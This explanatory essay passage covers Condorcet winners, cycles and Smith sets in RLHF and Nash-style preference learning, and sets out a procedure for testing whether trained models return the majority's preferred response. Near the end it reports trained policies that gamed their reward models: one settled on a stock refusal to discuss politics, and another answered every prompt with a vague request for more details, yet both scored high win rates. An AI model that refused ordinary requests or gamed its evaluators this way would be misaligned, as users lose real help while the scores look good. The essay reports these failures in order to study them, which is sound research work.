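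The chance of a Condorcet winner still goes to zero if some labelers don't follow the model, as long as more than ⌈m/2⌉ of the m labelers do. The others can have any rankings that don't depend on the rankings of those who follow it. With five labelers, for example, one can depart from the model.

### When the assumptions fail

The bound on the weights excludes the case in which one response is far better than the rest, and in that case a Condorcet winner is likely. Suppose one response has 9 times the combined weight of all the others. Each labeler then ranks it first with probability 0.9, and at least two of three labelers do so with probability 0.9³ + 3 · 0.9² · 0.1, or 97 percent. A response that most labelers rank first is the Condorcet winner, however long the list is. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the response's weight would have to grow with the list to stay at 9 times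 the others' combined weight, and it would eventually exceed the bound.

Bounded weights can produce unrealistic rankings when the list contains everything a model could write. Suppose a good answer has a weight of 100 and each of 9,900 nonsensical texts has a weight of 1. A labeler in the Luce model then ranks the good answer first only 1 percent of the time, whereas a real person would almost always do so. Bounded weights are more plausible for a handful of samples from one model, which tend to be of similar quality. With eight such samples and three labelers, a Condorcet winner exists about 73 percent of the time under impartial culture.

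Whether a Condorcet winner exists depends on the number of labelers as well as the weights. In the Luce model, a labeler ranks response i above response k with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_k), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with log λ as the reward. So if the weights are all different, the population's true preferences contain no cycle, and the response with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner. The cycles appear because only a few labelers vote on a long list. For a fixed list, the chance of a winner rises toward 1 as more labelers vote.

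So the theorem gives developers who collect three votes per pair good reason to expect cases with no winner, but it doesn't show that the public's preferences have no winner. The theorem also concerns very long lists of responses. With three labelers and equal weights, Liu and colleagues' explicit upper bound on the probability of a winner falls below 100 percent only at about 10^30 responses, although their simulations follow the predicted rate.

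### Cycles in real comparisons

Most measurements of cycles use language models as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compiled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions and tested three model judges. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7 percent of groups of three answers, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5-flash in 15.3 percent. The paper doesn't report how many groups it tested. Its main evaluation sample has 5,074 comparisons, about 70 percent of them from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people wrote the answers.

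Simple mistakes could account for rates of this size. Suppose a judge has a consistent ranking of three answers but reports each comparison wrongly with probability ε, independently. The reports form a cycle if only the comparison between the best and worst answers is wrong, or if only the other two are. The total probability is

ε · (1 − ε)² + ε² · (1 − ε) = ε · (1 − ε)

Errors in 5 percent of comparisons are enough to produce GPT-4o's rate, and errors in 19 percent are enough for Gemini's. All three judges disagreed with the human choice in over 30 percent of comparisons, so errors on this scale are plausible.

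Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *ELSPR*. They used Qwen2.5-Max to compare seven models' responses to the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval benchmark, and found that 68 percent of responses belonged to "non-transitive" groups. But this is a share of responses rather than of groups of three, and they define a group broadly. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. A non-transitive group consists of three or more responses, each linked to every other in both directions by chains of wins and ties, with at least one clear win among them. If A beats B but C ties with both, all three responses count, even though there is no cycle of wins.

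*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which tests Llama 3 judges on two public datasets, records an intransitive case whenever A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, so a tie between A and C can also count. Other studies define intransitivity differently, which makes rates hard to compare across studies. None of these rates measures how often a set of responses has no Condorcet winner.

Yu and colleagues also trained a smaller judge on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, with and without a filter. Within each non-transitive group, the filter orders the responses by their number of wins, as Copeland's rule does, and removes the verdicts that contradict this order. Filtering removed about a fifth of the data and lowered the share of responses that the small judge placed in non-transitive groups from 64.3 to 50.5 percent. Although the judge's verdicts became more consistent, its agreement with people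 rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles from preference data improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concludes that most of the cycles were noise. The evidence is indirect, because the procedure would also remove any real cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists circumstances in which real cycles could arise: near ties between answers that differ mainly in style, subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and groups of annotators with conflicting tastes.

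Researchers have also built cycles deliberately. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) takes responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and compares each pair on a different quality so that the results form a cycle. Its four test sets have 216 to 363 cases each, but the cases were selected for their cycles, so they don't show how common cycles are. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a similar construction and adds a fourth response that beats the other three. Preference models trained on these data first reached 75 percent accuracy by getting the three comparisons with the fourth response right and performing at chance on the others. They learned the cycle only later. This is encouraging for preference games, which need only the winner's comparisons to be right when a winner exists.

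None of these studies measures how often people's majority preferences among language-model responses form a cycle, or how often a winner exists. Researchers could measure both using data in which several people rank the same responses, such as the Habermas Machine data, where each member of a five-person group ranked the same four statements. If those people had ranked the statements at random, 86 percent of the groups would still have had a winner, so a measured rate would have to be clearly higher than that to be evidence of agreement.

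Such a study would also need to allow for people who contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two datasets of human ratings and finds that the typical annotator routinely gives similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart. Liu and colleagues assume that every labeler has a fixed ranking. If a labeler doesn't have one, that person's answers to repeated questions can form a cycle.

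### The Smith set

When there is no Condorcet winner, a method can still return a response from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it. A method that always returns a response from this set is called Smith consistent. It is also Condorcet consistent, because the set contains only the Condorcet winner when one exists. In the three-group cycle, the set contains all three responses.

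Without ties, one can find the Smith set by starting with the response that wins the most contests, adding every response that beats it, then every response that beats one of those, and so on until there are none left to add. This works because every response in the Smith set wins more contests than any response outside it. If s of the n responses are in the set, each member beats all n − s outsiders, while an outsider can beat at most the n − s − 1 other outsiders. For the same reason, a reward model fitted to majority labels with equal sampling ranks the whole Smith set above everything else. Standard RLHF doesn't guarantee this. In the five-labeler example, it returns y1, although the Smith set contains only y3.

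Liu and colleagues call the Smith set the "Condorcet winning set", but the term has another meaning in voting theory. Cai and Zheng use it for a committee of options for which no majority prefers any single outside option to every member. In the three-group cycle, the Smith set has three members, but y1 and y2 alone form such a committee, because only a third of the people prefer y3 to both.

NLHF without a KL penalty is Smith consistent. To see why, suppose that an equilibrium policy π returns responses outside the Smith set with probability w. Let s be the policy that samples from π but keeps only responses in the set, and let t be the policy that keeps only the others. Playing s against π gives

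P(s ≻ π) = (1 − w) · 1/2 + w · P(s ≻ t)

Every response in the set beats every response outside it, so P(s ≻ t) is above 1/2. If w is above zero, the total is also above 1/2, which cannot happen against an equilibrium policy, so w must be zero. If π returned only responses from outside the set, any member of the set would beat it, so π would not be an equilibrium policy.

Without ties, the equilibrium is mixed whenever there is no winner, and it then includes at least three responses. If it included only two, always returning the one that beats the other would win more than half the time against the mixture. With a Smith set of exactly three responses, the equilibrium uses all of them, but a larger set may contain responses that it never returns. Liu and colleagues give this example:

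| | over y1 | over y2 | over y3 | over y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| y2 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| y3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| y4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |

Here y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, y3 beats y4 and y4 beats y1, so all four responses are in the Smith set. The only equilibrium returns y1, y2 and y3 a third of the time each. It never returns y4, because y3 does as well as y4 against y1 and y2 and better against y3 and y4, so a player should return y3 instead. Counting wins would not separate y4 from y1, since each wins one contest, and their average vote shares are also the same. The equilibrium includes y1 because only y1 beats y2.

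### Payoffs that keep the policy mixed

Besides their condition for Condorcet consistency, Shi and colleagues give conditions under which a game with payoff Ψ(t) has a mixed solution or is Smith consistent. For functions that are continuous at 1/2, these further conditions concern the sum of the payoffs on the two sides of a contest:

- If a Condorcet-consistent game must also give a mixed policy whenever there is no winner, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) must be at least 2 · Ψ(1/2) for every t.
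- If the game must be Smith consistent, the sum must equal 2 · Ψ(1/2) for every t.

The argument for the condition on mixing compares two options for the first player. Always returning one response y guarantees a payoff of less than Ψ(1/2), because some other response beats y and a loss has a lower payoff than a tie. Copying the opponent's policy gives an average payoff of at least Ψ(1/2), because each pair of responses then comes up equally often in both orders, and the payoffs for the two orders average at least Ψ(1/2). So no single response can be the solution.

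A Condorcet-consistent payoff can still make the game return a response that loses to every other. Suppose y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, and y3 beats y1, each by 80 to 20, and a fourth response, y4, loses to each of them by 51 to 49. Let Ψ(t) = log t, so that the first player maximizes the average logarithm of its vote share. This payoff is Condorcet consistent, but log t + log(1 − t) is below 2 · log(1/2) for every t other than 1/2. Mixing the first three responses equally guarantees only (log 0.5 + log 0.8 + log 0.2)/3, or about −0.84, because log 0.2 is so low. Always returning y4 guarantees log 0.49, or about −0.71, so the game always returns y4.

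The square, Ψ(t) = t², has the opposite fault. It keeps the policy mixed, because Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) is never below 2 · Ψ(1/2), but it rewards large victories so much that the policy can include responses outside the Smith set. For example, six responses could form two groups of three, each with an internal cycle of 90 to 10 majorities. If every response in the better group beats every response in the worse one by 51 to 49, the Smith set is the better group, yet one solution of the game returns responses from the worse group about 45 percent of the time.

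The vote share and the log-odds log(t/(1 − t)) satisfy the equality, so both games are Smith consistent. A step function that depends only on which response won also works if a tie scores exactly halfway between a loss and a win, although it is not continuous. In practice, the equality requires a preference model whose estimates of P(y ≻ z) and P(z ≻ y) sum to 1. Shi and colleagues note that several models in use don't guarantee this. Averaging the estimates from both orders makes them sum to 1 and also removes position bias.

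### What each method returns on the same cycle

The three-group cycle shows how the main methods differ once no response can claim to be the winner. Pásztor and colleagues also consider groups of unequal size. Suppose 40 percent of people rank y1, y2, y3, another 35 percent rank y2, y3, y1, and the remaining 25 percent rank y3, y1, y2. Then y1 beats y2 by 65 to 35, y2 beats y3 by 75 to 25, and y3 beats y1 by 60 to 40. The table gives each method's result as the KL penalties go to zero, with equal sampling for the two reward models:

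| Method | Three equal groups | Groups of 40, 35 and 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on individual votes | Equal rewards, so the reference policy | Always y2 |
| RLHF on majority labels | Equal rewards, so the reference policy | Equal rewards, so the reference policy |
| NLHF | Each response a third of the time | y1 50%, y2 20%, y3 30% |
| Stackelberg leader | Any response is equally good | Always y1 |

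With unequal groups, RLHF returns y2 because y2 has the highest Borda score, 0.55, compared with 0.525 for y1 and 0.425 for y3. The Stackelberg leader returns y1 because its worst result, 40 percent against y3, is better than the worst results of y2 (35 percent) and y3 (25 percent). Majority labels give each response one win, so the reward model cannot rank them.

NLHF gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The probability of y1 therefore depends on y2's 50-point margin over y3, and has to be high enough to offset that margin. Liu and colleagues present mixed policies as a way to preserve minority preferences, but the probabilities here are far from proportional to group size, since y2, the second-largest group's favorite, gets the smallest one. NLHF also mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner, however large the minority is.

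The reference policy in the table is also sensitive to small errors in the rewards. A reward model fitted to a finite sample will give the three responses slightly different rewards by chance, and a small τ magnifies the effect of those differences. At τ = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 22,000 compared with the reference model. Standard RLHF is then likely to return one response nearly always because of sampling error rather than the labelers' preferences.

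Pásztor and colleagues prefer the Stackelberg approach for users who can ask for another answer. With groups of equal size, two independent NLHF samples include a user's favorite 56 percent of the time, and three samples include it 70 percent of the time. The leader's response and one revision include it 67 percent of the time. After a second revision, the user has always seen all three responses, because the follower replies to y1 with y3, to y3 with y2 and to y2 with y1.

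However, the leader alone is not Smith consistent. In the example with 80 to 20 majorities, each response in the cycle gets 20 percent in its worst matchup, while y4 never gets less than 49 percent. The leader therefore always returns y4, even though every other response beats it. It relies on the follower to replace y4 with a response that people prefer.

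## How to test whether a trained model returns the winner

To test a trained model, a developer has to identify the winning response from people's votes, then check whether the model returns it. If the model misses a known winner, either the method lacks Condorcet consistency or the training fell short. Passing any number of these tests can't prove that the method is Condorcet consistent, because that property covers all possible votes. But the more prompts the model passes, the less often it is likely to fail on similar ones.

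### The procedure

1. Choose the prompts. For each one, fix a list of four to nine candidate responses before anyone votes. Draw them from several models, so that the list contains weak answers as well as good ones, and merge paraphrases.
2. Ask many people about every pair of candidates, showing the two responses in random order.
3. Decide whether the votes show that one candidate beats all the others, show that none does, or leave the question open.
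4. Train each method on the same comparisons and from the same reference model, with several values of τ and several random seeds.
5. Measure how often each policy returns the winner. Also find its worst result against any single candidate, which is the smallest value of Σ π(y) · P(y ≻ z) over the candidates z.

Lists of two responses can't reveal a difference between methods, because RLHF, DPO, IPO and NLHF all favor the majority's choice between two responses. Longer lists can't either if the Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score. A small pilot vote can find prompts where the Condorcet winner and the response with the highest Borda score differ. The developer also needs a random sample of prompts to estimate how often the difference would affect users.

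The training comparisons need several labels per pair. With only one label per pair, a model trained with RLHF could pass a test based on those labels even on prompts where it doesn't return the population's Condorcet winner.

For one-word answers, the developer can read the probabilities directly from the model. For longer answers, people can estimate them by matching a few hundred samples to the candidates, and 300 samples give a margin of error of less than six percentage points. A sample that matches no candidate needs its own vote against the winner, because it might beat the winner.

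A policy that always returns the winner has a worst result of 50 percent. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) uses an equivalent measure, the duality gap, which is the best result any opponent gets against the policy minus the policy's worst result. These two numbers add up to 1, so a worst result of w means a gap of 1 − 2w. By the earlier bound for near misses, a policy with gap g returns the winner with probability at least 1 − g/(2d), where d is the winner's narrowest lead over an even split.

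Hosseini and colleagues' Best-of-Nash method can also help tell whether a failure comes from bad preference estimates or bad training. It draws N responses from the reference model, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and finds the equilibrium among those responses with a linear program, without training the policy. If it returns the winner and the NLHF policy doesn't, the preference model is probably adequate and the training is at fault.

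Best-of-Nash has a guarantee, but it can't replace a test. The gap is guaranteed to be at most 3 · ε · C, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C is one divided by the reference probability of the rarest response. With three equally common responses, an error of one percentage point and 64 samples, the gap is at most 0.09. A winner that leads each rival 60 to 40 then gets at least 55 percent of the probability. For open-ended text, the rarest response has a probability near zero, so C is very large and the bound guarantees nothing.

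### How many labels the test needs

When preferences between two responses are split almost evenly, a 95 percent interval of ±h requires 1.96² · 0.25 / h² labels. That is 96 labels for ±10 percentage points and about 2,400 for ±2. The table shows these numbers multiplied by the number of pairs. The corrected rows use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 percent error equally among the pairs so that all the intervals for a prompt hold at once with 95 percent confidence.

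| Precision | Labels per pair | 4 candidates, 6 pairs | 9 candidates, 36 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 576 | 3,456 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 14,406 | 86,436 |
| ±10 points, corrected | 174 or 256 | 1,044 | 9,216 |
| ±2 points, corrected | 4,350 or 6,388 | 26,100 | 229,968 |

These totals are for one prompt. At a minute per comparison, 3,456 labels take 58 hours and 86,436 take 1,441 hours.

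A developer who only wants to confirm a winner can skip most of this work. The developer uses a small pilot to pick the most likely candidate, then has new voters compare it with each of its rivals. With nine candidates, that takes eight contests instead of 36. These contests need no correction for multiple comparisons. If the candidate is not the winner, it lacks a majority in at least one contest, and it would be falsely confirmed only if it won that contest clearly by luck. The chance of that is at most 2.5 percent, whatever happens in the other contests.

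Confirming a winner is harder, because the test must show that the response beats every rival. Suppose a response leads each of eight rivals 60 to 40, and different people vote in each contest. With 96 labels per contest, the confidence interval for a given contest lies wholly above 50 percent only about half the time, so all eight intervals do in only about 0.4 percent of tests. Raising that chance to 90 percent takes about 430 labels per contest, or 3,440 in total. With three rivals, it takes about 350 per contest, or 1,050 in total. If the response leads each of the eight rivals only 51 to 49, the test needs about 44,000 labels per contest, which few developers could afford.

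To show that no winner exists, the developer has to find a clear defeat for every candidate. This claim needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because a real winner with eight rivals could lose any of its eight contests by chance. Dividing the allowed error rate among the eight contests roughly doubles the number of labels needed for the same precision.

One person who ranks nine responses supplies a vote on each of the 36 pairs, so 96 people could provide all 3,456 votes. The corrections remain valid because they don't assume that votes on different pairs are independent. But the votes on any one pair should come from different people, because 96 labels from five labelers are weak evidence about anyone else's preferences.

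Existing data support only limited versions of the test. The Habermas Machine rankings identify the winner for each five-person group exactly, so they can be used to check whether a method returns that group's winner. But five votes can't establish what a larger population prefers. If the population were evenly split, even a 5 to 0 result would occur by chance one time in 32, or 3.1 percent of the time, which is above the 2.5 percent threshold.

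### A controlled comparison with three colors

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew the winner in advance. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model without instruction tuning, to name its favorite color from a short list. Their simulated population had the preferences of the five labelers, with red as y1, green as y2 and blue as y3. For each of 2,048 comparisons, they drew two colors and one voter at random. That gives about 680 votes per pair, enough to leave little doubt about a 60 to 40 majority.

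They trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with the self-play algorithm SPO:

| Votes | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue only, blue preferred 3 to 2 | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The five labelers' rankings of three colors | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three equal groups whose majorities form a cycle | Green, always | Each color about a third of the time |

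The results match the theory, including RLHF's switch from blue to red when green joined the list and its arbitrary choice in the cycle.

Conditions were close to ideal, particularly for SPO. Neither method had a KL penalty. SPO used the exact vote shares from the dataset, while RLHF had to learn a reward model from the same data. The researchers also filled a tenth of every SPO batch with an equal mix of the three colors, so every batch included the winner. The two methods also used different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs, but these differences are unlikely to explain why RLHF chose red, since the theory predicts that choice and RLHF chose blue when there were only two colors. The experiment doesn't show that SPO would find a winner among long answers, where it would have to estimate the votes and discover the best response by itself.

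### Why a higher win rate is not enough

Papers on NLHF usually report how often people or a judge model prefer the new model's answers to a baseline's. This win rate is an average over the baseline's responses, which is a Borda score when there is one prompt. Another response can therefore have a higher win rate than the Condorcet winner. For example, if the baseline always returns y2 to the five labelers, a model that returns y1 has a win rate of 100 percent, compared with only 60 percent for a model that returns the winner, y3.

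A more realistic baseline is the starting model. Suppose it returns each of the three responses equally often. The table compares policies from earlier examples, using the measures in the test procedure:

| Policy | Returns the winner | Worst result against a candidate | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, τ = 0.1 | 4% | 40% | 63.0% |
| NLHF, τ = 0.1 | 64% | 46% | 57.3% |
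| Always y3 | 100% | 50% | 56.7% |

The win rate puts the three policies in the opposite order from the other two measures.

Choosing a saved version by its win rate can cause the same mistake within one training run. In the earlier self-play run on these votes, the win rate against the starting model peaks at 58.8 percent after 11 rounds, when the policy returns y3 only 58 percent of the time. The win rate then falls toward 56.7 percent as the policy gets closer to always returning the winner. A developer who kept the version with the highest win rate would stop too early.

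A direct comparison between two models is more informative, but mainly when a model loses. On a prompt with a winner, a model that always returns it gets at least half the votes against any opponent. A clear loss on such a prompt therefore proves that the model doesn't always return the winner, while a victory may only mean that the opponent is worse.

### Experiments with longer answers

Pásztor and colleagues compared RLHF, NLHF and their leader-follower method on open-ended prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, using prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues in which human annotators scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a separate reward model for each quality and treated the five models as voters, counting simpler answers as better on complexity and shorter answers as better on verbosity.

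They chose the settings for each method by its win rate against the original model, and then compared all the policies. RLOO and Nash-MD are the algorithms they used for RLHF and NLHF. Each entry is the row policy's average share of the five votes:

| | over the original | over RLOO | over Nash-MD | over the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59% | – | 39% | 39% |
| Nash-MD | 72% | 61% | – | 50% |
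| Leader | 73% | 61% | 50% | – |
| Follower | 80% | 66% | 59% | 61% |

The follower beat every other policy here, but these results are averages over prompts, so they don't show that it returned the winning response to any given prompt. An equilibrium policy without a KL penalty would get at least half the votes against any opponent. The Nash-MD policy got 41 percent against the follower, so its duality gap was at least 0.19 on average. With a 3-billion-parameter starting model, Nash-MD beat the follower 51 to 49.

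Pásztor and colleagues could have used the same preference model for a direct test. They collected 20 responses to each validation prompt, five from each of four models, and compared every pair. They report cycles for 57 percent of the prompts, but not how often a response beat all the others. For the remaining 43 percent, some response or set of identical responses must have beaten all the others. Counting how many of those winners came from each model would have taken little extra work.

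Some policies with high win rates also gave poor answers. RLOO's policy had settled on a stock refusal to discuss politics. It still averaged 59 percent against the original model, because it won 89 percent of the comparisons on complexity and 85 percent on verbosity, though only 32 percent on helpfulness. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a leading policy with an 85 percent win rate answered every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. Such an answer could even be a true Condorcet winner if each of the five qualities counts as one vote, since it needs only one vote besides complexity and verbosity for a majority.

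The group's larger experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model and AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers with those of a fixed baseline. After an adjustment for the judge's preference for long answers, the leader scored 35.0 percent and a DPO model trained from the same starting point scored 33.4 percent. Without the adjustment, the scores were 25.6 and 40.2 percent. The ranking depends on whether scores are adjusted for length, and neither comparison identifies a winning response.

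Hosseini and colleagues also evaluate their methods by win rates. On three preference datasets, Best-of-Nash and a faster self-play version did substantially better than the base model, and on TLDR, a summarization dataset, they matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. Best-of-Nash uses the preference model to compare every pair of sampled responses, so checking whether one response beats all the others would need no further comparisons.

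### Model judges in place of people

A language model can judge thousands of pairs quickly, which removes most of the labeling cost but introduces other errors. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare models' answers to AlpacaEval prompts. Across four sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4 to 8 percent of prompts, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21 to 23 percent. Both judges are old, and newer ones may do better.

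Part of the inconsistency came from position bias. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the scores worked better than choosing one order at random, reducing inconsistency by 17 to 44 percent for stronger judges. Averaging still can't pick a winner when a judge has no preference between the answers and always picks the first one, because the result is a 50 to 50 split.

Xu and colleagues found that when GPT-4-Turbo judged 20 models, their ranking depended on which model served as the baseline. They recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0 to 96.4 percent. But when every pair is compared equally often, those scores rank the models by Borda score, which may not put the Condorcet winner first. A developer who wants the model that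 beats every other should look for it in the pairwise results.

Even a consistent judge's verdicts don't measure what a majority of people prefer. Xu and colleagues calculate a judge's preference from the probabilities it assigns to the two possible verdicts. A value of 70 percent therefore describes one judge's confidence, and the share of people who agree may be different. Asking the same judge a hundred times only narrows the interval around that judge's opinion. A panel of different judges does have a majority, but the developer chooses which judges to include, as with the five qualities in HelpSteer2.

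Small error rates also add up. If a judge has an independent 90 percent chance of matching the human majority in each contest, it gets all of a winner's contests right 73 percent of the time with three rivals and 43 percent with eight. A judge is therefore more useful in the pilot than in the final vote. It can compare all 36 pairs among nine responses and suggest a candidate, and people can then vote on that candidate's eight contests. If the candidate loses one, the response that beat it is a sensible one to test next.
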